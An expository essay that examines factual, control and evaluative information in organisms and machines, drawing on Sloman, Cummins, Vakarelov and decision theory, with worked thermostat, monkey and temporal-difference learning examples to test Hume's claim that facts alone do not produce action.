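# Factual, control and evaluative information in organisms and machines, and Hume's claim that facts alone do not produce action

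## What it means for an organism or machine to use information

Animals, people and some machines act on more than one kind of information. Factual information concerns how things are, were or will be. Control information specifies what to do or achieve, or how to do it. Evaluative information ranks states, outcomes or actions as better or worse for some agent or purpose. These distinctions are of interest largely because of the claim that factual information, however much of it an agent holds, produces no action without the other kinds. The claim goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote about reason and passion rather than information. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Birmingham, restated it for animals and machines.

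Hume's claim that facts alone do not produce action bears on an old philosophical dispute over whether a belief can motivate anyone. It also bears on experiments in which an animal or a patient seems to know something but fails to act on it, and on the design of artificial agents, where engineers often build the part that predicts separately from the part that scores outcomes. Applying the claim to any of these requires some account of what it means to use information.

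### Content and Shannon's measure

The word "information" has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* reports that surveys fail to converge on one, and it quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, warning that different writers had given the word different meanings. Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, calls information a partly indeterminate "cluster concept", a loose family of cases with no sharp test for membership. He does not see this as a serious problem because he thinks good definitions usually come after a good theory. People talked about iron and water, for example, long before anyone could explain either in terms of atoms.

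One sense of the word does have an exact definition. Shannon information, according to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the entropy H of a discrete random variable, which is a quantity that takes one of a list of possible values, each with some probability. If the value x has probability p(x), then

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. Suppose a fig tree might be in fruit at any one of eight places in a forest, all equally likely. The entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and a signal that settles the place removes 3 bits of uncertainty. If one place has a probability of a half and the other seven share the remainder equally, the entropy drops to about 2.4 bits, because there is less left to find out.

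Shannon's entropy, H, depends only on the probabilities of the messages. Eight equally likely reports have an entropy of 3 bits, and so do eight equally likely orders to go to different places, or eight equally likely false rumours. H therefore does not distinguish a report from an order or a truth from a falsehood. This suited Shannon, who wanted to know how much traffic a channel could carry, but it makes H the wrong tool for sorting information by what an agent does with it. *Control Information Theory* (2007) makes a similar criticism of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It argues that the field's founder, Norbert Wiener, never had a functional definition of information because he adopted Shannon's statistical approach, which cannot directly measure content or meaning.

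Information, in the sense that matters for action, is about something, so it can be false or go unfulfilled. If a monkey remembers the fig tree as being by the river when it is on the ridge, the memory is false. An order to climb the tree is neither true nor false, but the monkey can fail to carry it out. Some philosophers reserve the word "information" for truths, which excludes both false beliefs and goals. Sloman uses the word more broadly, and explaining behaviour requires this broader usage because an animal acts on its errors through the same mechanisms by which it acts on its knowledge.

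Content also depends partly on things outside the animal. Sloman points out that a person's spatial and causal relations to the Eiffel Tower help determine what the person's thought of it is about, so a true belief about a distant object can become false without the believer knowing. If a storm brings down the fig tree overnight, the monkey's memory of it becomes false even though nothing in the monkey's brain has changed.

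### Needs, functions and information-users

Many things carry information that they never use, such as a tree whose rings show its age. Sloman and his colleagues Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz explain information use in terms of needs in *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes* (2005). A need is something a system requires to survive, go on working or reach some further end. A part or state of the system has a function when it serves to meet needs. The heart's function, for instance, is to pump blood, although it also makes a noise. An information-user is a system with needs, stored energy, and sensors whose information guides how the system uses that energy.

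Comparing a rock with an insect shows what the definition excludes. A rock on a hillside warms and expands in the sun, so its size carries information about the temperature, and it rolls if something pushes it. But the push supplies the energy, the slope and the rock's shape determine its path, and the rock has no needs that the outcome could affect. An insect on the same hillside carries its own fuel. A few molecules of scent, with far too little energy to move the insect's body, can change which way it walks, and the change tends to bring it food.

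This fits a broader division Sloman had drawn in 2002 between machines that manipulate matter, energy or information. One physical object can do all three, and a machine need not be man-made. The sun, for example, is a machine that transforms energy. On his account, every living organism is also an information-processing machine. It uses information about its surroundings to find nourishment and mates and to avoid harm, and its reproductive mechanisms use information about the organism's design.

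An insect can need water without anything inside it representing that need. Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz distinguish sensors that register needs from sensors that register facts, and they use "goal" to mean an enduring representation of a need. Such a representation is useful because it outlasts any one attempt to meet the need. A monkey that finds its usual route to the fig tree flooded can keep the goal of reaching the tree and try another way, whereas a creature that merely turns toward the smell of figs has nothing to guide it once the wind drops and the smell is gone.

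A warehouse robot needs charge to keep moving boxes, but the boxes matter to the warehouse's owner, so it is fair to object that the need is really the owner's. This objection counts against saying that the robot has interests, but much less against saying that it uses information. Using information requires only some standard by which the robot's use of energy succeeds or fails, and the owner's purposes supply one.

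### The three kinds in one animal

Suppose a monkey knows where a fig tree is, has the goal of reaching it, and prefers figs to leaves. Its knowledge of the tree's position is factual information, which can be accurate or inaccurate. Control information covers both aims and methods, so it includes the monkey's goal and its knowledge of how to cross the gap between two branches. The monkey can carry out either of these or fail to. Its preference is evaluative information, which ranks figs above leaves for this monkey but doesn't specify where the figs are or how to reach them.

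The same content can be factual or control information, depending on what the rest of the system does with it. "The monkey is at the fig tree" can be the monkey's belief once it has arrived and its goal before then. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gives the example of a man who thinks that fairies live in his garden and aims to keep them happy. A neighbour can represent both the belief and the goal without sharing either. The man's goal is control information for him, but it is factual information for the neighbour, who represents it as a fact about the man.

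An agent that can represent another agent's beliefs and goals has to keep those representations away from their normal uses, or it would act on them as if they were its own. Sloman describes architectures that hold information in an "encapsulated" form for this purpose. Encapsulation would also be useful to an agent with no other minds around it, because planning and thinking about what might have been require it to represent situations without taking them to be real.

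### Direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish believing from wanting by direction of fit, meaning whether a mismatch between a state and the world tends to be followed by a change in the state or a change in the world. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), although the phrase came from other writers. A man shops from a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if both lists include butter and the man comes home with margarine, the mistakes are of different kinds. The detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper should go back for butter, because changing his list would not fix his mistake.

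The monkey's memory of the tree resembles the detective's list, because the memory tends to change if the monkey arrives and finds no tree. The monkey's goal resembles the shopper's list, because the monkey tends to move to where it is trying to be. Both tendencies have exceptions. People cling to beliefs against the evidence, and a tired animal gives up a goal without having changed anything in the world. Direction of fit therefore describes how a state normally works or what it is for, and not necessarily what happens in a single episode.

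Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz draw a similar contrast in terms of function. A desire-like state has the function of getting the system to change or preserve something, and a belief-like state has the function of supplying information that desire-like states can use. The suffix "-like" allows the terms to apply to insects and simple machines without implying that these have beliefs and desires in the full human sense. By these definitions, a belief-like state cannot perform its function unless there is a desire-like state to use its information. This already favors Hume, but it follows from the definitions rather than from any study of animals, so the claim that facts alone do not produce action needs independent support.

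Evaluative information fits the scheme less well. The monkey's preference for figs is not mistaken in the way a false memory is, even in a forest that has only leaves. The preference also doesn't have to make the monkey go anywhere, whereas a goal would.

### Explicit and implicit encoding

Information is explicit when a system holds it in a structure that the system can store, copy or alter, and implicit when it exists only in how the mechanism works. For example, a small wheeled robot might have two light sensors, with the left one driving the right wheel and the right one driving the left wheel. Brighter light on the left speeds up the right wheel, so the robot turns toward the light. No part of the robot holds an instruction to approach light, although an onlooker might describe it as following one. To make the robot avoid light, someone would have to uncross the wires so that each sensor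 drives the wheel on its own side.

Software offers clear cases of explicit control information. Sloman describes SimAgent, his group's toolkit for experimenting with agent designs. It stores the rules that drive an agent in memories that the running program can edit, so an agent could in principle extend its own architecture. Catriona Kennedy, a member of the group, built an intrusion-detection system in which several monitors watch a computer system and one another. When a monitor detects that an intruder has tampered with a module, it restores the module's original code, which is possible only because that code is stored in a form that can be copied.

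Many cases fall between the crossed wires and the editable rules. Sloman contrasts enduring representations that serve many purposes with transient contents that exist only while a program tests a condition or selects an option. A thermostat's setting lasts, and a person can change it, but the device uses it for only one comparison. A monkey's memory of a fig tree might guide a trip today and a detour next week, and might also help the monkey think through a trip it never makes. This last use belongs to what Sloman calls deliberative mechanisms, which do "what if" reasoning about possible futures, whereas older reactive mechanisms respond automatically to a triggering condition. "What if" reasoning seems to require explicit encoding, since the system has to vary a description of the world while the world stays the same.

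Information does not need the form of a sentence or a map to have content. Any control system that acquires and uses information has what Sloman calls semantic competence. He includes systems whose information consists entirely of changing numbers, such as most neural networks.

All three kinds of information can be implicit. An animal's internal clock keeps running at roughly 24 hours in constant darkness, so its mechanism embodies a fact about the Earth's rotation that the animal cannot consult. The robot's crossed wires embody an aim in the same way. A ranking can consist only of relative strengths, as when sugar drives an insect's feeding more strongly than starch does. But allowing implicit information means that when a creature acts with no detectable goal, a defender of the claim drawn from Hume can always reply that the goal is implicit in its wiring. The reply may be right, but without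 an independent way to tell what a mechanism implicitly encodes, it protects the claim from any possible counterexample.

### Where the classification comes from

Sloman separated factual from control information in a 1992 lecture, published in 1993 as *The Mind as a Control System*. He introduced evaluation gradually. His 2002 list of the extra mechanisms that a human-like mind would need included motives, attitudes, "standards & values", and comparators for weighing one motive against another. His 2005 chapter with Chrisley and Scheutz lists evaluations among the desire-like states, together with preferences, pleasures, pains, goals and intentions. Sloman returned to the general question in a 2011 book chapter, *What's information for an organism or intelligent machine*.

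This report assembled the list of three from these works; it is not Sloman's own. The 2005 scheme instead has two broad families, belief-like and desire-like, and puts evaluations in the second. Separating evaluative information matters to the argument because it lets us ask whether an agent could have goals without evaluations, or could rank outcomes without being moved to do anything about them.

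*Control Information Theory* uses the term "control information" differently, as part of a general account of what information does in purposeful systems, "from genomes to empires", rather than as a category alongside factual and evaluative information.

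## Factual and control information

A thermostat is about the simplest device that uses both factual and control information. In an old mechanical model, the sensor is a metal strip with brass on one face and steel on the other. Brass expands more than steel as it warms, so the strip bends, and the amount of bend indicates the room's temperature. A dial sets the target temperature. When the room is colder than the setting, the free end of the strip touches an electrical contact, which completes a circuit and turns on the heater. As the room warms, the strip bends away and breaks the circuit.

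The bend of the thermostat's strip is factual information, because it can match or fail to match the room's temperature. The set-point, the temperature on the dial, is control information about what to achieve. The wiring is control information about how to achieve it, by running the heater when the room is too cold and at no other time.

Any one of these can go wrong while the others are fine. Suppose the dial is set to 20°C. If the strip has aged and bends as though the room were two degrees warmer than it is, the room settles at about 18°C, and someone needs to recalibrate the strip. If the heater runs out of oil, the room is also too cold, but the strip is accurate and the setting is not met. If an electrician connects the contact backwards, so that the heater runs when the room is too warm, a room that starts at 21°C will keep getting hotter even though nothing is wrong with the strip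 or the dial.

These faults help make the definitions more exact. A state carries factual information for a system if the system's use of it depends on the state matching how things are, were or will be. Otherwise, the state is in error. A state carries control information if the system uses it to bring something about, keep something as it is, or act in a particular way. A mismatch then means that something remains undone. A system can also faithfully carry out a bad method, as with the reversed wiring, but the method is bad only relative to some goal.

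A device can hold the same content both as a prediction and as a target. Some programmable thermostats learn how quickly a house warms up, so that they can start the heater at the right time. Suppose the room is at 16°C, the target is 20°C at seven in the morning, and the device has a stored estimate that the room gains two degrees an hour. It starts the heater at five. Its prediction and its target now have the same content, that the room will be at 20°C at seven. If the room has reached only 18°C by then, the device corrects its prediction by lowering the estimate to one degree an hour, so that on a similar morning it would start at three. It also keeps the heater running to reach the target.

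Fresco (2013), writing about information processing in computers, similarly divides information into factual and instructional. Control information is a slightly broader category than instructions, because it includes goals without steps for reaching them.

### Which parts count as information

Every part of the thermostat affects what the heater does, even the screws that hold the case to the wall, so influencing behaviour isn't enough to make something information. The metal strip differs from the screws because its bend varies with the temperature and the rest of the device responds to that variation. The dial's setting also varies, but with what the householder wants. The wiring stays the same from day to day, so it carries information only implicitly. A digital thermostat can replace the wiring with a stored rule that has the same effect.

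In *The cognitive agent*, Vakarelov sets a stricter test. An information system must have one part, M, that mediates between inputs and outputs, and another, P, that adjusts M according to how the whole system stands in relation to its goal. His example is an imaginary bacterium that can live on two nutrients, one of which has harmful side effects. A sensor for the nutrients acts on a control gene, which switches the cell between three metabolic cycles, one for each nutrient and a default for when neither is present. The cell also makes a compound in proportion to its general health. This compound binds to the control gene, so that the cell uses the harmful nutrient only when it is in danger of starving. The control gene is M, and the mechanism that makes the compound is P.

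Without P, the bacterium would be what Vakarelov calls a reactive system, with a more or less fixed relation between what it detects and what it does. That works while the environment stays much the same, but nothing in the system registers whether the response is succeeding. A thermostat also seems to fail the test. It has feedback, since the heater warms the strip, but no part of it changes how the strip controls the heater if the arrangement works badly. The thermostat and the householder together would probably pass, because the householder turns the dial down when the bills are too high.

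On Vakarelov's account, the goal also determines which differences in the world M can carry information about. The bacterium's surroundings vary in many ways, but only three conditions matter to its control gene: the preferred nutrient is present, only the harmful one is present, or neither is. The thermostat's strip bends differently at 12°C and at 15°C, but with the dial at 20°C the heater responds to both in the same way, so the device uses only the fact that the temperature is below 20°C. Simple systems therefore tend to hold facts in a form that already suits their purposes. These are still facts, because whether the temperature is below 20°C does not depend on what anyone wants.

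Vakarelov's test may be right for his aim of saying what cognition is, but it is too strict for examining whether facts alone can produce action. In a creature with a fixed response, a fact seems to lead straight to a movement. Excluding such creatures by definition would remove some of the most difficult cases for Hume's claim before anyone had examined them.

In *Control Information Theory*, Peter Corning defines "control information" as the capacity to control how a purposive system acquires and uses matter and energy. He holds that it doesn't exist until a system uses it. A red traffic light gives control information to a driver who stops, a little to a driver who sees it and carries on, perhaps with a faster pulse, and none to a driver who never notices it. An unread book has only potential control information. A lie also counts as control information if it changes what someone does.

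Corning measures control information by the energy it controls:

I = ln A_u − ln A_i

Here A_u is the energy that the system can control, and A_i is the energy it uses to gain and exercise that control. If a thermostat controls 10 kilowatt-hours of heating a day and uses one watt-hour for sensing and switching, the ratio is 10,000 and I is about 9.2. If the heater is ten times as powerful and there is ten times as much heating to control, I rises to about 11.5, although the thermostat is unchanged. Corning accepts results of this kind, pointing out that a driver and a cyclist make about the same effort to steer, but the driver's effort controls far more work.

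Corning's term includes some factual information and excludes some control information in the original sense. The smell of smoke is factual information, but it becomes control information in Corning's sense if it gets someone to leave the building. Corning would not count a goal that a person never acts on, even though it specifies something to achieve. At a trial, he writes, only the verdict is control information, because the testimony doesn't by itself produce definitive action. His definition requires an effect on behaviour, so it can't help to test whether facts have such effects without a goal. From here on, "control information" has its original meaning.

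### Fact sensors and need sensors

In their 2005 chapter, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz divide sensors by function. A fact sensor supplies information about how things are, whereas a need sensor detects that the system lacks something and starts or steers activity to remedy the lack. Sloman gives the example of seeing an apple, which can help a hungry person pick it up and eat it or an angry person pick it up and throw it at someone. The percept provides the same facts in both cases, such as the apple's location and size, and serves either motive equally well, so it has no motivational role of its own.

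Both kinds of sensor can respond to the same physical condition, but they differ in how the information is used. The level of sugar in a person's blood is as much a fact as the position of an apple. Inside the body, a sharp fall in blood sugar helps produce hunger, whose function is to get the person to eat. But if a nurse reads the same level from a meter, the reading is factual information for the nurse, who might bring the patient some juice, change a dose of insulin or just write the number down.

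The apple example holds the percept fixed and varies the motive, and the behaviour changes. The behaviour also changes if we hold the motive fixed and vary what the person sees or believes. A hungry person who sees an apple reaches for it, one who sees an empty bowl goes to the shop, and one who thinks the apple is made of wax leaves it alone. So hunger has no particular behaviour of its own either. However, hunger determines what would count as success in all three cases, namely getting something to eat, while the sight of the apple sets no such goal. The example makes this difference in function clear, but it doesn't prove that every percept is equally neutral. In an animal that snaps at anything small that moves, a single signal might both inform and direct.

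How a system represents a fact also affects how many purposes the fact can serve. Sloman contrasts systems limited to changing quantities with systems that can also handle structures, such as maps, sentences and pictures, whose parts are related to one another. The thermostat's strip holds a single quantity, which is useful for little besides comparison with a set-point. A person who sees an apple behind a glass of water can use the relation between the two objects to reach around the glass, move the glass first or tell someone where the apple is.

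Seeing the apple also takes some activity. If the apple rolls closer, its image blurs, and a muscle in the eye changes the shape of the lens until the image is sharp. The state that drives this refocusing is desire-like in Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz's sense, because its function is to change something. It is subordinate because it serves to keep the percept accurate, whatever the person intends to do with the apple. A belief-like state can therefore contain a desire-like part without being a desire for the thing it represents.

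Refocusing is a possible counterexample to the claim that facts alone do not produce action, since perceiving something moves parts of the body. Eyes turn toward a noise, and a dog sniffs to sample a scent better. Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz can reply that the movement comes from the subordinate desire-like part. A critic might say that this only renames part of the belief. That would be fair if the movement were the only evidence for the desire-like part, but the eye provides separate evidence. After eye drops paralyse the focusing muscle, most people can still see and recognise an apple across the room, but they can't bring a nearby one into focus. The drops disable the part that makes the adjustment and leave much of the factual information in place.

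Sloman considers arrangements like this a common solution to a general design problem. A single mechanism that could handle every circumstance would be very complicated, so it is often simpler to add a second that monitors the first and adjusts it or switches to another. Vakarelov's P does this for his bacterium. The monitoring mechanism needs factual information about how the first is performing and control information about what to do if it performs poorly, so both kinds of information recur at each level.

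### Goals, plans, skills and triggers

Control information ranges from goals, which leave nearly everything about the method open, to triggers, which leave almost nothing open. A person mending an electric kettle might use several forms of it in a few minutes. The goal is a kettle that boils water. The plan is to check the plug, then the fuse and then the heating element. Opening the plug without stripping the screws takes skill. If the person's finger touches hot metal, a reflex pulls the hand away.

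A goal specifies a state of affairs to bring about, preserve or prevent. Some goals can be completed, such as mending a kettle, but a thermostat has to keep returning the room to its set-point because the room will cool again. Goals can also be dormant. Sloman notes that states such as grief, infatuation and obsessive ambition may last for years and come back easily, without affecting behaviour all the time. A dormant goal is still a motive because it can influence behaviour even when it isn't doing so.

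A plan specifies steps, usually with an order and some conditions. For example, a plan for repairing a kettle might be to replace the fuse if it has blown and otherwise test the element. When a plan is explicit, a person can look for mistakes in it before acting, change one step or give a copy to someone else. Plans depend on factual information. If the kettle has no fuse, nobody can carry out the step of replacing it, and if the fault is in the wall socket, the person may complete every step without fixing the problem.

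Skills supply details that plans omit. The instruction "loosen the screw" doesn't specify how hard to press, and the right pressure changes as the screw begins to turn. A skilled person adjusts to resistance many times a second, so a skill uses factual information continuously and can't be just a stored sequence of movements. Most of this control information is implicit. People who do the job well often can't describe how much pressure they use, and a description wouldn't help a beginner much.

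A trigger links a condition to a response without representing what the response is meant to achieve. Vakarelov gives the example of fixed action patterns, stereotyped behaviours described in many species, although he doubts that many animals are purely reactive. Sloman describes a more elaborate trigger, the "alarm" mechanism. It constantly monitors what is going on, and when it detects an emergency it can quickly take over many other processes and make the animal freeze or flee. Because it has to be fast, it uses rough pattern recognition instead of reasoning, so it will sometimes raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. Training can make both errors rarer. A higher-level mechanism can also change how easily the alarm interrupts other activity, which is roughly what happens when someone learns not to flinch.

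Of these forms of control information, goals and triggers can start behaviour, but plans and skills specify only how to do something. A person can read a recipe out of curiosity and never cook the dish, and a pianist doesn't start playing whenever there is a piano in the room. This difference matters for Hume's claim, because an agent with every fact, plan and skill but no goals or triggers might still do nothing. To produce action, facts need the kind of control information that specifies what to achieve or when to respond.

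### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers have discussed plans and skills mostly in terms of knowledge. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case. He was attacking the view that acting intelligently always means first considering some truth or rule and then acting on it. Ryle pointed out that people can tell good jokes even if they can't state any principles of humour, and that someone could learn all the maxims of chess and still play badly. He also argued that the view leads to a regress, because people can also consider a rule well or badly.

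Ryle thought that knowing how consists of dispositions, but he distinguished these from mere habits. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark attends to each step, is ready for a slip and learns from it, while a person walking on a pavement from habit does much less of this. Ryle's distinction is close to the one between a skill, which varies what it produces to suit the circumstances, and a trigger, which produces much the same response each time.

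Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They argued that "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammatical structure as "Hannah knows where to find a bicycle", and that to know where to find a bicycle is to know a fact, that one could find it in a certain place. By analogy, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride one. They also denied that knowing how to do something is the same as being able to do it. A master pianist who loses both arms can no longer play, but arguably still knows how to.

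Stanley and Williamson recognised an obvious difficulty. Suppose Hannah can't ride a bicycle, and a friend points to a passing cyclist and says, "That is a way for you to ride." Hannah now seems to know that the cyclist's way of riding is a way for her to ride, but she still doesn't know how to ride. Stanley and Williamson answered that she must grasp the way under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly as something for her to do and not just something to look at. They suggested that thinking of a way in this mode involves certain complex dispositions. Appealing to dispositions helps with Hannah's case, but it also brings back much of Ryle's account of knowing how.

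If Stanley and Williamson are right, some control information has a close counterpart in factual information. "Turning the screwdriver like this is a way to loosen the screw" can be true or false, so it counts as factual. But it doesn't set the goal of loosening the screw. Knowing it also isn't enough to move the hand with the right pressure, which is why Stanley and Williamson needed the practical mode of presentation. Their argument is more about what the word "knowledge" covers than about whether a system needs anything besides facts to act.

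### What a program contains without representing it

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, illustrates the difference between facts and methods with FIXIT, an imagined computer system that diagnoses faults in household appliances. FIXIT could store the belief that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, or it could store a rule to check whether an appliance is plugged in if it doesn't start. To work out from the belief that it should check the plug, FIXIT would also need the goal of starting the appliance and some way of reasoning from ends to means. With the rule, it can check the plug without this reasoning.

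Cummins thinks that the belief and the rule differ in content, not just in format, although most artificial intelligence researchers had concluded after years of argument that storing knowledge as statements or as procedures was a matter of convenience. A system with the rule can act on it directly, whereas a system with only the belief has to work out what to do, which makes it slower and prone to different mistakes. This difference gives some support to treating factual and control information as separate kinds, at least where a system stores both explicitly.

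A system can also have a rule in two ways. FIXIT might hold the rule in its memory, where it can consult it, or the rule might be an instruction in the program that FIXIT runs. Cummins holds that FIXIT knows the rule only in the first case. In the second, it behaves in accordance with the rule but can't use it as a premise or check it against evidence. He compares this with a rubber band, which stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching. FIXIT still doesn't know the rule if the program's text is on the computer's disk, because the software that runs FIXIT reads that text and FIXIT itself doesn't.

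Cummins takes his main example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett had heard a programmer say that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early, although nothing in the program represented that aim. Cummins takes the remark to be about "inexplicit information", his term for roughly the same thing as implicit information, and describes several ways a system can have it.

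He calls one of them control-implicit information. Suppose a program that tests electrical circuits always verifies the power supply before it checks the capacitors. Whenever it is checking capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, because it couldn't have reached that point otherwise. This information lies in the order of the program's steps together with the step it has reached, and the program doesn't store it anywhere. Despite the name, the content in this example is factual. "Control" refers to the flow of control, a programmer's term for which instruction runs next.

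The early queen moves could come about in a similar way. A chess program might consider its least valuable pieces first and go on to more valuable ones only if it finds no acceptable move. If it scores moves mainly for aggression, which is hard to achieve in the opening, the lesser pieces will seldom offer an acceptable move. The program will then soon consider the queen, even though its designer might have expected this order to keep the queen at home. In effect, the program assumes much too early in the game that nothing else is aggressive enough.

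Information can also lie partly in the surroundings, and Cummins calls this kind domain-implicit. Directions to his house might consist of left turns, right turns and a number of houses to count. They carry information about where he lives, but a person could find the place only by following them, on the ground or on a map. Similarly, a chess program might habitually expose its queen early because good players tend to answer its opening tactics by drawing the queen out. Cummins says early deployment of the queen would then be the opponent's goal and not the program's.

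Claims about implicit information need to be testable, and in these examples they are. An engineer can read the circuit tester's program, reorder the steps and confirm that reaching the capacitor step no longer guarantees a working power supply. Someone could also change the chess program's scoring and see whether the queen stays at home. Such checks are much harder to do on an animal's nervous system.

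Cummins also reaches a conclusion close to Hume's, that the knowledge in a system can affect its behaviour only because of the instructions the system executes. A rule stored in memory likewise does nothing until the program passes control to it. But an executed instruction isn't much like a desire. FIXIT can't weigh its instructions against one another or give one up, and it doesn't represent what they are for. If Cummins is right, his argument supports the claim that facts need some kind of control information to produce behaviour, but it gives much less support to the claim that they need a desire.

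## Evaluative information, and whether action needs it

Cummins's FIXIT can't weigh its instructions against one another because nothing in the system ranks them. Evaluative information supplies such a ranking, whereas a goal only divides possible outcomes into those that meet it and those that don't.

### Goals and rankings

Research on automated planning has a stock example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, used it to show the limits of goals as guides to action. One plan might get the monkey a bruised banana after an hour's climbing, and another a whole bunch in a minute. Both meet the goal, so it gives no reason to choose between them. If no available plan is sure to produce bananas, the goal gives no guidance. The monkey could also get its bananas and then slip on a peel, which may be worse than going hungry.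 Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, add that goals can't express degrees of satisfaction or a preference for one goal over another.

A preference order can settle these choices. For any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and the order is transitive, so an agent that prefers figs to bananas and bananas to leaves also prefers figs to leaves. Wellman and Doyle use such an order to define goals. Roughly, something is a goal if the agent never prefers to be without it when everything else is equal. Being dry is a better candidate for a goal than wearing a raincoat, which fails this test because a person prefers to wear one in the rain but prefers not to indoors.

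In general, though, goals don't determine a full ranking of outcomes. Suppose the monkey wants to eat bananas and stay dry. Other things being equal, meeting both goals is better than meeting only one. But the goals don't determine whether a wet monkey with bananas is better off than a dry monkey without them. Planning programs often fill such gaps with an extra scoring function. Wellman and Doyle think this is backwards, because they regard preferences as fundamental and goals as a convenient approximation to them.

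Their definition deliberately omits part of what a goal does. They point out that adopting a goal involves some commitment to pursuing it, as well as a view of what is desirable. A person may think for forty years that life by the sea would be better than life in town and never plan to move. Such a person has the ranking but lacks the commitment that would lead them to act on it.

### Positive and negative affect

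An animal can also evaluate its situation without comparing a set of outcomes. In their 2005 chapter, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz define affect by what a state disposes a system to do. Affect is positive if the system tends to prolong, strengthen or repeat the state, and negative if the system tends to end, weaken or resist it.

A lizard might stay on a rock while it is pleasantly warm, moving back into the sun when a shadow reaches it, and leave when the rock gets too hot. It doesn't need a stored list that ranks warm rocks above hot ones, because the ranking can be implicit in these two tendencies.

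These definitions don't require feeling, so they are easy, perhaps too easy, to apply to insects and machines. A heating system tends to keep a room at 20°C once the room reaches that temperature, so it seems to qualify as having a very minimal kind of positive affect. Anyone who finds that absurd will want the definitions to require more than a disposition, such as a state that affects many of the system's activities at once.

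A tendency to act may not always be a favourable evaluation. The short essay *Affect, Drive, and Evaluation* (2007) distinguishes pleasure, behavioural force and reflective endorsement, and argues that they need not occur together. For example, a compulsion might make someone check a lock for the tenth time, even though they get little or no pleasure from it and judge it a waste of time. Experiments on wanting without liking suggest that something similar happens in animals.

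### Reward, value and utility

Decision theory and machine learning use numbers for evaluative information, but the numbers don't all measure the same thing. A utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. If the agent always knows what its actions will lead to, only the order of the utilities matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 will produce the same choices as 100, 7 and 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the relative sizes of the utilities also matter.

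Reward is a signal that a learning system receives step by step and works to increase. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, use the word for the positive value that an animal ascribes to an object, an act or an internal state. They note that this value isn't a fixed property of the object, since the same food can be worth more to a hungry animal.

Value, in this technical sense, looks further ahead than reward. The value of a situation is the sum of all the rewards that the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

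V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, E stands for the expected amount, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Everything after the first term is just the value of the next situation, multiplied by γ. The sum therefore reduces to the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

where s is the present state and s′ is the next one. If the agent has a choice of actions, V(s) under the best policy is the largest value that the right-hand side takes for any of them.

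Suppose a monkey is sitting at a fork in a branch. It can eat the leaves within reach, for a reward of 2, after which there is nothing more to gain. Or it can jump a gap, which takes effort and so has a reward of −1, and eat figs on the far side for a reward of 10. Let γ be 0.9. The problem is easiest to solve backwards. The far side has a value of 10. At the fork, jumping is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, while eating the leaves is worth 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2. The fork therefore has a value of 8, and the monkey does best to jump.

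If there are figs on the far side only half the time, that side is worth 5 and the jump is worth 3.5. If the figs are certain but γ is only 0.2, the jump is worth 1 and the leaves become the better choice. The odds of finding figs are a matter of fact, and γ represents how much delay matters to the monkey. Changing either one changes the value of the jump, so a value combines factual and evaluative information. A value can also be inaccurate, as when a monkey values the jump at 8 but the far tree has no figs.

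Researchers disagree about whether one number per step can represent all of an agent's goals. *Re-biologizing RL* (2025) addresses this dispute by comparing the number to evolutionary fitness, which also combines many things that matter to an organism into one quantity.

### Prediction errors and dopamine

A monkey exploring a forest doesn't have a table of rewards to work backwards from. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s, allows a system to learn values as it goes along. After each step, the learner compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus its discounted estimate for where it is now:

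δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

V̂ is the learner's current estimate of V, and δ is the prediction error. The learner then changes V̂(s) by δ multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate.

Suppose the monkey always jumps, its estimates all start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.5. On the first trip, the jump gives an error of −1, so the estimate for the fork falls to −0.5. The figs then give an error of 10, which raises the estimate for the far side to 5. On the second trip, the jump is just as tiring, but it now leads somewhere with an estimate of 5. The error is −1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 4, so the estimate for the fork rises to 1.5. After many trips, the estimates settle at 8 for the fork and 10 for the far side, as the Bellman equation requires. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* gives the intuition that a sudden but predictable rise in value means the learner had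 undervalued the states that came before it.

Schultz and his colleagues argued that some neurons in the midbrain, which release the chemical dopamine, signal an error of this kind. The evidence came from recordings of single neurons in monkeys learning to touch a lever for fruit juice when a light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and received no juice, the neurons fired below their resting rate at the moment the juice would have come, more than a second after the light. In the model, δ is positive for an unexpected reward, zero for an expected one and negative when an expected reward doesn't arrive.

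The neurons responded in the same way to a piece of apple as to juice. Their bursts therefore carried little information about the reward beyond how much better it was than expected, which makes them unusually close to a purely evaluative signal. But the neurons still need factual information, because the dip in their firing depends on something in the brain that keeps track of when the juice is due.

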